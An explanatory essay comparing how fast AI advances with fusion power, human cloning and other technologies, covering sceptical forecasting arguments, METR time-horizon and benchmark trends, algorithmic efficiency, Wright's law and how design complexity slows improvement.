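# How fast AI advances compared with fusion, cloning and other technologies

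## What is being compared when AI is set beside fusion and cloning?

Nuclear fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, the process that powers the Sun. Physicists have tried for some seventy years to generate electricity from it, but no fusion power plant exists yet. The US government began funding the work in 1951, according to IFP, an American think tank. Human reproductive cloning would mean the birth of a child with the same genes as another person. It began to look practical after 1996, when Dolly the sheep became the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby.

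Fusion and cloning both come up when someone predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within a few years. AGI usually means an AI system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, though the definition is disputed. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI, like fusion, to always be a few years off. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) makes the same comparison as a joke, with twenty years instead of five or ten. Dave Karpf, in a 2024 essay on old issues of WIRED magazine, compares AGI with cloning.

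### How a large AI model is made

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models or grew out of them. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, often many billions, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random. In training, a program feeds the model some text, has it guess the next fragment, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that runs. The result is a file, which anyone who has it and suitable chips can copy and run.

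Training and running an AI model both take compute, meaning computing work and the chips that do it. Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by finding better methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that achieve the same performance with less compute. The two gains multiply. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to match last year's score, a developer who also triples their chips gets roughly the result the old method would give with nine times the original number of chips. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress. That share matters to the comparison because developers can adopt better methods without waiting for a factory to be built.

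### The two sceptical arguments

The joke that fusion power is always a fixed number of years away is told with ten, twenty or thirty years. Turchi (2022) gives a more careful version in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to the magazine Physics Today, drawn from 60 years around plasma physics. When the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away; at 20 it was 20 years away, and at 30 it was 30. Read literally, this is worse than the joke, because each decade of work pushed the promised date back by two decades instead of one.

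As an argument about AI, it runs like this:

1. Since the 1950s, people with real expertise have given dates for fusion power.
2. Those dates passed or moved back, and no plant delivers electricity.
3. People who now give dates for AGI are in a similar position. They know the field, many of them have money or reputation riding on it, and the thing they are dating doesn't exist yet.
4. So their dates deserve little trust.

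The conclusion concerns forecasters and is not direct evidence of how hard AGI is. An untrustworthy date could be wrong in either direction. The argument favours "later" because fusion's dates were too early, so it depends heavily on whether AI forecasters share that particular bias or only the general uncertainty. The fusion record is also less clear-cut than the joke suggests. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot forecasts made between 1986 and 2025 and infer that a conventional magnetic reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University, whom Gizmodo quotes in *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*, reviewed 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and found a more nuanced picture. Both sides have an interest in the question, since Rafelski and Steinmetz favour rival routes to fusion and Takeda is chief strategist of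 a fusion start-up.

In a harsher version of the argument, AGI should be even later than fusion because it has no agreed theory behind it. Fusion is late even though physicists know the laws that govern it and have detailed designs, and governments have paid for a very large machine. The weak point is the assumption that understanding sets the pace. Engineers can learn from the physics exactly how hard a job is without the job getting any easier, and AI developers have repeatedly improved systems whose inner workings they can't explain.

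The cloning argument has a different target:

1. After Dolly, human cloning looked technically close, and some people wanted it.
2. From this, prominent voices concluded that someone would do it, whatever the law said.
3. Nobody credibly has.
4. People now call AGI inevitable on the same two grounds, feasibility and demand.
5. So feasibility and demand are not enough to make AGI inevitable.

Richard Seed, a physicist who announced in the late 1990s that he would clone a human, said, "There's no way you can stop science." Karpf hears the same argument when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claims that if his company doesn't build AGI, someone else will. Karpf reads talk of inevitability as a way to move the discussion from "if" to "when" and so skip the question of whether the technology is desirable.

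A reader can accept the argument from fusion and reject the one from cloning, or the reverse. People have tried very hard for a long time to develop fusion power and have not succeeded, but it is much less clear that anyone seriously tried to clone a person. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who works on the biosciences, pointed out in *'A real mystery'* (2020) that scientists had had solid proof for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos, and that many countries had never banned reproductive cloning, yet nobody had announced an effort to make a baby. If the obstacle was biology, cloning looks more like fusion. If it was law, disgust or lack of interest, cloning bears on whether societies can decline a technology rather than on how fast engineers can improve one.

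### The reply and the counter-reply

The usual reply to both arguments is that AI is software. This reply relies on the idea of a design cycle, the time it takes to build and test a design and then produce an improved one. A team whose cycle takes days can correct its work hundreds of times in the ten years another team might need for a single cycle. ITER, the international fusion experiment, rests on a design that Rafelski and Steinmetz date to about 40 years ago, and its schedule now runs to 2039. Anyone attempting to clone a human would have to wait out a pregnancy before knowing whether the child was healthy. A programmer can change an AI training method and start a small test run the same morning.

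AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates very sharply within a few years, depends heavily on this point. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes the scenario's claim that "improved algorithms can be almost immediately applied to train better AIs". If AI systems find these improvements themselves, the result is a software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods used to train its successors without needing more chips.

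But being software can't fully explain why AI advances quickly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of training against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for some 20 years, because each stage has to go through painstaking field trials. Both run on software, but they progressed at different speeds because a chess program can be tested inside a computer, while a car has to be tested on the road.

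The counter-reply is that AI depends more on physical resources and other people than the word "software" suggests. It needs chips and electricity, and then it needs firms, regulators and customers to accept it. Astral Codex Ten describes two bottlenecks. Compute limits how fast AI improves, while factory build times and regulation limit how fast AI changes the economy. With both limits in place, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy (including chip factories), and uses that to improve a little more, in a cycle that takes decades.

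AI 2027's objection applies to the first bottleneck, because smarter researchers get more out of the chips they already have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the disagreement over the second bottleneck. Those who expect rapid change think highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. Their opponents expect approvals, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure to slow adoption however capable the systems become. Evidence from today's AI can't fully settle this, since the optimistic case concerns systems that don't exist yet.

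### Four clocks

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "progress" to mean different things. There are at least four ways to measure a technology's progress: when someone first demonstrates it, how fast its performance improves, how fast its cost falls, and how fast it spreads through society. A technology can move quickly on one measure and slowly on another. Sceptics who say that fusion is late usually mean that a working power plant is late, while enthusiasts who answer that AI doubles every few months are talking about performance. Both claims can be true, but they don't answer each other because they use different measures.

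Whether fusion has had its first demonstration depends on whether the test is a net gain of energy from the reaction or a net gain of electricity, which is what matters for the grid. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion reaction for 2.05 megajoules put in, as The Daily Upside reports in *Will Power-Hungry AI Be the Catalyst for a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough?*. That is an energy gain of about 1.5, not counting the much larger amount of electricity that the lasers drew. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă"*, which relays a Financial Times report.

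Cloning is in a similar halfway state. To make Dolly, researchers removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep and gave it a jolt of electricity. STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. Its curious no one has tried* (2020) reports 250 failures before it worked. Scientists have since cloned human embryos, but every claim of a human clone has proved unfounded, according to Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*. AI systems that hold a conversation or write working code are long past their first demonstration, but people who define AGI differently will also disagree about whether, and when, it has been achieved.

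The second clock measures capability progress, meaning improvement in what the best existing system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Fusion has done well on this measure. IFP notes that modern machines run far hotter and for far longer than early ones, which shows that a technology can improve for decades without yielding a usable product. Cloning's record is more mixed. Researchers have cloned a range of mammals, but Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* reported in 2010 that about 25 percent of cloned animals had overt problems. AI has improved quickly on most published measures of capability.

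Cost is the measure of progress that people most often forget. Nobody knows what fusion electricity costs, because there is no plant to take figures from. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) studies projected costs, which are all anyone has. Human cloning has no price for a similar reason. In AI, algorithmic progress lowers the cost of any fixed level of performance almost by definition, though a developer may well spend the savings, and more, on building a stronger model.

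A technology's spread has two parts. Adoption lag is the time between its invention and its first use in a given country, firm or group. Depth of use is how widely and intensively people use it once it arrives. Neither fusion nor human cloning has begun to spread in either sense. Some fusion companies promise commercial energy from 2028, but Antena 3 quotes ITER's chief scientist, Alain Becoulet, as saying that no fusion plant will connect to the grid in the next five to ten years.

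AI's adoption lag has been short. Anthropic (2025), which has a commercial interest because it sells AI models, reports that 40% of US employees say they use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. *AI Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, gives a similar figure of 40% for US adults, but cites an estimate that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) accounts for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Adoption also depends on different factors than capability does. A video answer published by O'Reilly ties the speed of adoption to how fast people change their behaviour and organisations work out new business models, neither of which a shorter training run would speed up.

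### From a doubling time to a yearly factor

Reports of AI's pace often come as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. To turn it into a yearly factor, divide 365 by the doubling time in days, which gives the number of doublings in a year, and raise 2 to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days)

A quantity that doubles every 120 days doubles about 3.04 times in a year (365 ÷ 120), so it grows by a factor of about 8.2 (2 to the power 3.04). A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in a year. Modest differences in estimates of the doubling time lead to large differences in the yearly factor. If the doubling time is 90 days instead of 120, the factor is nearly 17 instead of about 8.

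One quantity researchers track this way is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. If the horizon doubled every 120 days as new systems appeared, after a year it would be a little over eight hours, about a working day. This would not make the systems eight times as useful, since a firm may have little use for a system that fails half the time. The calculation also assumes that growth stays steady all year, and only measurements can show whether it does.

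## How fast do AI, other software and physical technologies improve?

Knowing how fast technologies normally improve helps us judge whether AI is unusually fast. Nobody has measured the rate for most technologies, because doing so requires many years of performance data, which are scarce. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put the rates known by then at between 3 and 65% a year, depending on the technology. Performance usually grew exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year.

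### An estimate for every patented technology

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate the missing rates. They first divided US patents into domains, each a body of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific knowledge. Magnetic and optical data storage would therefore be separate domains. They grouped the patents by looking for overlaps between the US and international patent classification systems. This produced 1,757 domains, which cover 97% of the US patent system according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

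They then had to estimate rates of improvement from the patents. Patents cite earlier patents, and the citations form a network in which some patents are much more central than others. Magee's group already had data on how fast 30 technologies had improved, and those whose patents cited very central patents tended to improve faster. This may be because they benefit more from advances made elsewhere. Singh and his co-authors used the formula linking centrality to the measured rates to estimate rates for all the domains that had no measurements.

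The resulting rates run from 2% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216% a year, for a type of information-exchange software. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) reports that the average is 19%, which means doubling about every four years. Robotics improves by 18.5% a year, slightly below average despite its reputation for speed. The 20 fastest domains are all related to software. For computer chips, MIT News gives 42% a year in its text and 36.5% in a chart caption. Most of the domains that improve faster than chips are also software.

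These figures are model estimates, and nobody measured most of the technologies directly. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in measured rates, leaving about a third unexplained. The software estimates are the least reliable. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over the long run, and a prediction of 216% lies far outside the 3 to 65% range that Basnet and Magee reported. The ranking, with software at the top, is more believable than the exact numbers. The estimates also date from 2020, before today's large language models, so they don't measure current AI.

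Physical technologies can also improve exponentially, as software does. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared hypotheses about technological progress and found that information technologies follow the same form of curve as other technologies, only faster. Solar power now costs 0.1% as much per watt as it did 70 years ago, a fall of about 9% a year, according to research by Farmer's group reported by Supply Side Liberal. The group found that the cost of nuclear power rose.

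### Many algorithms barely improve at all

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and many algorithms have a history precise enough for researchers to measure their progress directly. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, a simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n × log n. For a million items, the better one takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, or about 50,000 times fewer.

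Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because someone had found a way to turn an impossibly slow calculation into a manageable one. The rates also depend on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---:|---:|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
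| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

A yearly average can also be misleading about how progress happened. Chips improved fairly smoothly, whereas algorithms tend to improve in rare, large jumps. For example, the first method for building an optimal binary search tree (a structure for looking things up quickly) took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a much faster method, and Hu and Tucker found an even faster one that year. Nobody had found a better exact method by the time Sherry and Thompson wrote, fifty years later.

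Some algorithm families have stopped improving because they have already reached the best possible growth rate. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, cite earlier work showing that about half of the problems studied have reached this limit. Accepting a slightly wrong answer can sometimes get around it, but Li and colleagues found that only about 20% of 118 important problems had benefited. Memory use has improved even less than speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (2025) found that nearly 80% of families show no improvement in memory use since their first algorithm.

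This weakens the claim that AI must advance quickly because it is software, but it doesn't show that AI will stall. Neural networks, the type of program behind large language models, give approximate answers, and Li and colleagues suspect that many will lack the guarantees that good approximate algorithms have. An AI model can still be useful without a guarantee, and developers judge it by its average performance on real tasks rather than the worst case that mathematicians study.

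### What AI's own measurements show

The best-known measurements of AI's pace come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

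Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's values for a series of leading models:

- **GPT-4** (March 2023): 4 minutes
- **o1** (December 2024): 40 minutes
- **GPT-5** (August 2025): 3 hours
- **Claude Opus 4.6** (February 2026): 12 hours

The first three are OpenAI models and the last is Anthropic's. The horizon grew 180-fold from the first model to the last, over about 35 months, which is roughly sixfold a year. The yearly rate depends on the period chosen.

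The last value is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had little evidence of where its abilities end. Using those two limits in the same calculation gives yearly growth of about fourfold to elevenfold. Even the low end is far above the rates in the patent study. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a score of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next big model. METR warned there in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

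METR's estimates also depend on its choice of tasks and statistical methods. In January, METR (2026) reported that enlarging its task set had lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, although the models were the same. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

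On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker where judgment matters. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

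Another approach is to combine many tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and benchmarks tend to become too easy for AI models within a few years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes long-run trends hard to draw, because each new benchmark has its own scale and its scores can't simply be joined to the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch scores GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

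AI progress at Anthropic may be speeding up. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as of October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

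There are good reasons to treat this speed-up as provisional. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts the speed-up but concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

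### Less compute and lower prices

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute a fixed level of performance requires. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracked an image-recognition benchmark from 2012 to 2019 and found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a halving time of about 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the compute needed falls by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

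Older software has also sometimes kept pace with hardware. In 2013, Katja Grace, an AI researcher, compared the two in fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, but advised readers to treat her figures as optimistic, since fast-moving problems attract attention and are often easier to measure. Her warning also applies to AI, because the tasks that a computer can score automatically are also the easiest to train models on.

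Prices have fallen much faster than the compute estimates would suggest. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But prices can fall without better algorithms, either because chips get cheaper or because a company accepts a smaller profit to win customers.

### The rates side by side

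The table compares these figures with those for some physical technologies. Where a source gives a doubling or halving time, or only the first and last values of a series, the yearly rate is calculated from those.

| Quantity measured | Yearly rate | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task AI completes half the time | Grows about 6-fold (4 to 11) | 2023–2026 | Lee, from METR's values |
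| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises about 14 points | 2024–2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | Falls about 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 2012–2023 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | Falls about 1.7-fold | 2012–2019 | *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* |
| Price of a fixed AI benchmark score | Falls 9- to 900-fold | Up to 2025 | Epoch AI |
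| Speed of the median algorithm family, problem size one million | Rises 15% | Since each family's first algorithm | Sherry and Thompson |
| Performance of computer chips | Rises 42% | Long-run trend (Moore's law) | MIT News |
| Performance of robotics | Rises 18.5% | Patent-based estimate | Supply Side Liberal |
| Cost per watt of solar power | Falls about 9% | About 70 years | Supply Side Liberal |
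| Cost of nuclear power | Rises | About 70 years | Supply Side Liberal |

AI's rates in the second column are very high, but they don't show that AI is improving fastest overall, because the rows measure different achievements that can't be converted into a common unit. A doubled time horizon means that a model can handle longer tasks at the same success rate, while a halved price means that the same work costs less. Fusion researchers track the triple product, which combines the fuel's density, temperature and confinement time. Doubling it brings a reactor closer to energy gain but doesn't produce any electricity for the grid.

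The same AI progress can look explosive or ordinary depending on the unit. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew 45-fold, from 4 minutes to 3 hours. On the Epoch index, the two models differ by 24 points, or 19%, though the percentage means little because the index has no natural zero.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model that can do the shorter ones can do most of the longer ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within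 this easier range. The later rise, from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, was beyond it, so Fithian's result makes recent progress look more impressive.

### Benchmark gains and useful work

Benchmark scores can also improve more than usefulness does. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test, but Second Thoughts points out that they were still useless for most tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a related complaint about time horizons, which METR measures on tasks that a computer can score, that involve no other people or AI agents, and that seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits, but Witkin goes much further and doubts that we can learn anything of substance from the benchmark. That seems too strong, since a model that completes longer programming tasks has plainly improved at something.

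Data from real workplaces are a better test of how much this matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and argues that it handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. These data cover only a few months, and the companies chose what to release, but they come from actual work, which METR's original tasks could only approximate.

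Current scores can also lead people to underestimate future progress. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, he thinks past scores are a poor guide, because they may stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Measuring progress on the tasks in that table would have produced no figures for the abilities that people now care about most.

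## Why can software usually be improved faster than machines or organisms?

How far engineers get in a year depends on how long their design cycle is, what each trial costs, how many trials they can run at once, how much they learn from each one and whether they can undo a failure. A programmer whose change breaks something can restore the previous version, but an aircraft engineer can't undo a crash. Engineers also have to copy the successful design, which takes seconds for a program, whereas a second power station may cost almost as much as the first.

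Software can usually be tested, revised and copied much faster than living things. A cattle breeder waits years to learn whether a mating produced a good animal, can't shorten the pregnancy, and can spread a good animal's genes only through more pregnancies.

Some machines can be tested and improved faster than others. Turchi recalls that people used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was always thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He credits frequent trials with a short turnaround, and worries that useful fusion demonstrations are too big and expensive to repeat as often or as quickly.

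### A worked example

Suppose a software team finds a 5% gain every two weeks. The gains multiply, so after 26 of them in a year, performance has improved by a factor of 1.05^26, or about 3.6. Suppose a second team spends ten years designing, building and testing a machine that performs twice as well as the last one. That single gain is far bigger than 5%, but averaged over ten years it is a yearly factor of 2^(1/10), or about 1.07.

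The software team can stay ahead of the machine even if most of its attempts fail. If only one fortnight in four produces the 5% gain, performance still rises by 37% a year. The machine would catch up only if the software's average gain per fortnight fell below 0.3%.

But over ten years, the original assumption of a constant 5% gain produces a 320,000-fold improvement, which is reason to doubt the assumption. Real teams tend to use up the easy improvements first, and their later gains depend on how progress relates to the number of attempts.

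### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aerospace engineer, published a study of what aircraft cost to build. Unit cost fell by roughly the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern in many other products and call it Wright's law:

c(y) = c(1) × y^(−α)

Here y is cumulative production (every unit made so far), c(y) is the cost of the latest unit, c(1) is the cost of the first, and α measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of y multiplies unit cost by 2^(−α), a percentage drop of 1 − 2^(−α), which is called the experience rate. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of α, which makes the 200th unit 20% cheaper than the 100th.

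Solar modules are the standard example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 megawatts in 2019, nearly 21 doublings, while the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. That is a fall of about 24% per doubling. Our World in Data calculates 19.3% from the same figures, but this seems to be a mistake, because the calculation uses the change in price per doubling (31%) as if it were the exponent α. An average over many studies gives 20%, the rate most people quote.

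Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, so the yearly fall in cost depends on how often production doubles. With an experience rate of 20%, cost falls by 20% a year if cumulative production doubles every year, but by only about 4% a year if doubling takes five years. Solar power has had both a good experience rate and frequent doublings. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), its output grew by 44% a year for 30 years, which means that it doubled about every 23 months.

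When production grows this steadily, Wright's law gives the same forecast as assuming that costs fall exponentially over time. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested both methods on 51 products and technologies and found that they predicted costs about equally well.

The curve also can't show by itself that experience lowers cost, since people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. The Second World War offers a cleaner test, because governments ordered weapons largely regardless of price. Our World in Data describes research which found that prices fell as wartime production rose, and that the decline slowed again once demand shrank. However, Lafond and colleagues cite a study of fields where costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. It seems safest to treat experience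 as Way and colleagues do, as a stand-in for factors that are harder to measure, such as effort and research spending.

### What interlocked parts do to progress

Wright's law doesn't explain why α is large for some technologies and small for others. McNerney and colleagues tried to derive α from a technology's design. They simplified an earlier model in which a technology consists of parts, each with its own cost, and engineers improve it by random trial and error.

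In a simple model, a technology has a single part, whose cost c lies between 0 and 1. At each attempt, the engineer draws a new cost at random from that range and keeps it only if it is lower than the current one.

1. The chance that the new cost is lower than c is c itself. At a cost of 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred does.
2. A successful draw lands halfway between 0 and c on average, so it saves c/2.
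3. The average saving per attempt is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2.

Progress slows as the design gets better, because successes become rarer and each one saves less. After many attempts, the cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. (The exact average is 1/(1 + t). The shortcut above gets the shape right but overstates the cost by up to a factor of two.)

Now suppose that changing one part forces changes in others, so that d parts get new costs together. The engineer keeps the new set only if its total cost is lower. That takes several lucky draws at once, and the chance of success shrinks in proportion to c^d instead of c. The model also has a number γ (gamma) for how hard it is to find a better version of a single part, which changes the chance to c^(γd). Multiplying by the size of the saving, which is still proportional to c, gives the average change per attempt:

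dc/dt ≈ −K × c^(γd + 1)

K is a constant. Dividing both sides by c^(γd + 1) and integrating gives c^(−γd) = γdKt + a constant. When t is large, the constant stops mattering, and

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)), so α = 1/(γd)

This is Wright's law with attempts in place of units produced, and it shows how much interlocking parts slow improvement. With γ set to 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if each part can be changed alone, 8 times as many if three parts must change together, and 1,024 times as many if ten must. The total number of parts does not affect α, so a technology can have thousands of parts and still improve quickly if engineers can change them separately.

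In real designs, some parts are more entangled than others, so McNerney and colleagues replace d with "design complexity", or d*. For each part, they find the change that could improve it while involving the fewest parts, and d* is the largest of these numbers. The part that is hardest to improve therefore determines how fast the whole design improves. If there is only one such part, the simulated cost stays flat for long stretches and drops suddenly when that part improves. If many parts are equally hard to improve, the drops average out and progress looks smooth.

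The model also leads to a different conclusion from the worked example, because t counts attempts instead of years. If two teams start together with γd equal to 3, and one makes 100 times as many attempts a year, that team's cost ends up 4.6 times lower (the cube root of 100). After the early years this ratio stops growing, because each further year adds the same proportion to both teams' total attempts, so both costs fall by the same percentage. To keep cost falling at a steady yearly rate, a team has to increase its attempts exponentially. Short design cycles make that easier, but in AI it also takes more and more chips and power.

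McNerney and colleagues assume in their model that engineers search blindly, but they acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better, and that results could change if each attempt built on the current design instead of starting afresh. Training an AI system is far from a blind search, because the program calculates which way to adjust each parameter, however much the parameters depend on one another. The people who design the training methods have no such calculation to guide them, so McNerney and colleagues' model may fit their work better.

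It also needs more testing. The original paper proposed comparing design diagrams of real technologies with their cost histories but didn't do so. This is hard partly because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately.

### Why some machines improve faster than others

Physics is one reason the parts of a machine can be hard to change separately. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that carry power. An electrical source transfers the most power when it and whatever it feeds match each other, so engineers can't freely change one without changing the other. Designers of such machines also make one part do several jobs to keep size and weight down, and they spend much of their effort on side effects such as waste heat. Chips handle information, which makes them easier to divide into parts that don't disturb each other. Waste heat affects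 computers too, so the difference is one of degree.

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), a review of published experience rates, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt apply the same idea to clean energy, sorting technologies by design complexity and by how much builders have to customise them. Schmidt suggested a simple test for complexity in an interview with Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* The test is whether upgrading one component means changing many others. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine fitted with longer blades may fall apart.

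A nuclear power station is an extreme example of a machine that is slow to improve. Engineers can't fully simulate it or test it in a laboratory, so they learn many things only after building one. Schmidt points out that they then have to wait for the next huge plant to try an improvement, and it may not work there. Countries that build only one or two plants each may not share what they learn.

Customisation causes a different problem, because knowledge from one site may not apply at the next. A solar panel looks much the same in India, Switzerland and the United States, but the design of a biomass power station depends on which organic material is available locally to burn. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), much of the knowledge behind a highly customised technology can quickly become obsolete in a new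 setting.

A complicated manufacturing process seems to help a product get cheaper, even when the product itself is simple. Making a solar module takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers cut costs by slicing silicon thinner and wasting less of it. They could try each change on a running production line and soon see the result. Schmidt doubts that a stone axe would ever get much cheaper, because making one takes only about five steps. His team had not yet published this finding when he told Roberts about it.

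Unit size also affects how fast a technology improves. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies from small devices to large power plants and found that costs fell faster with cumulative production when units were smaller. A factory that makes a million small units has far more chances to learn than a company that builds ten large plants. Smaller, cheaper units also tend to have fewer components and shorter lives, so owners replace them with new versions sooner. In data on 350 electricity projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants tended to go further over budget, while larger solar and wind plants tended to have smaller overruns.

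Unit size explains only about a third of the variation in experience rates, so it can't reliably predict them. There are also good reasons to build big. Basnet and Magee cite a finding that doubling the size of a blast furnace reduces its cost by about 40%. An engineer who chooses the larger furnace gets that saving immediately but has fewer chances to learn later.

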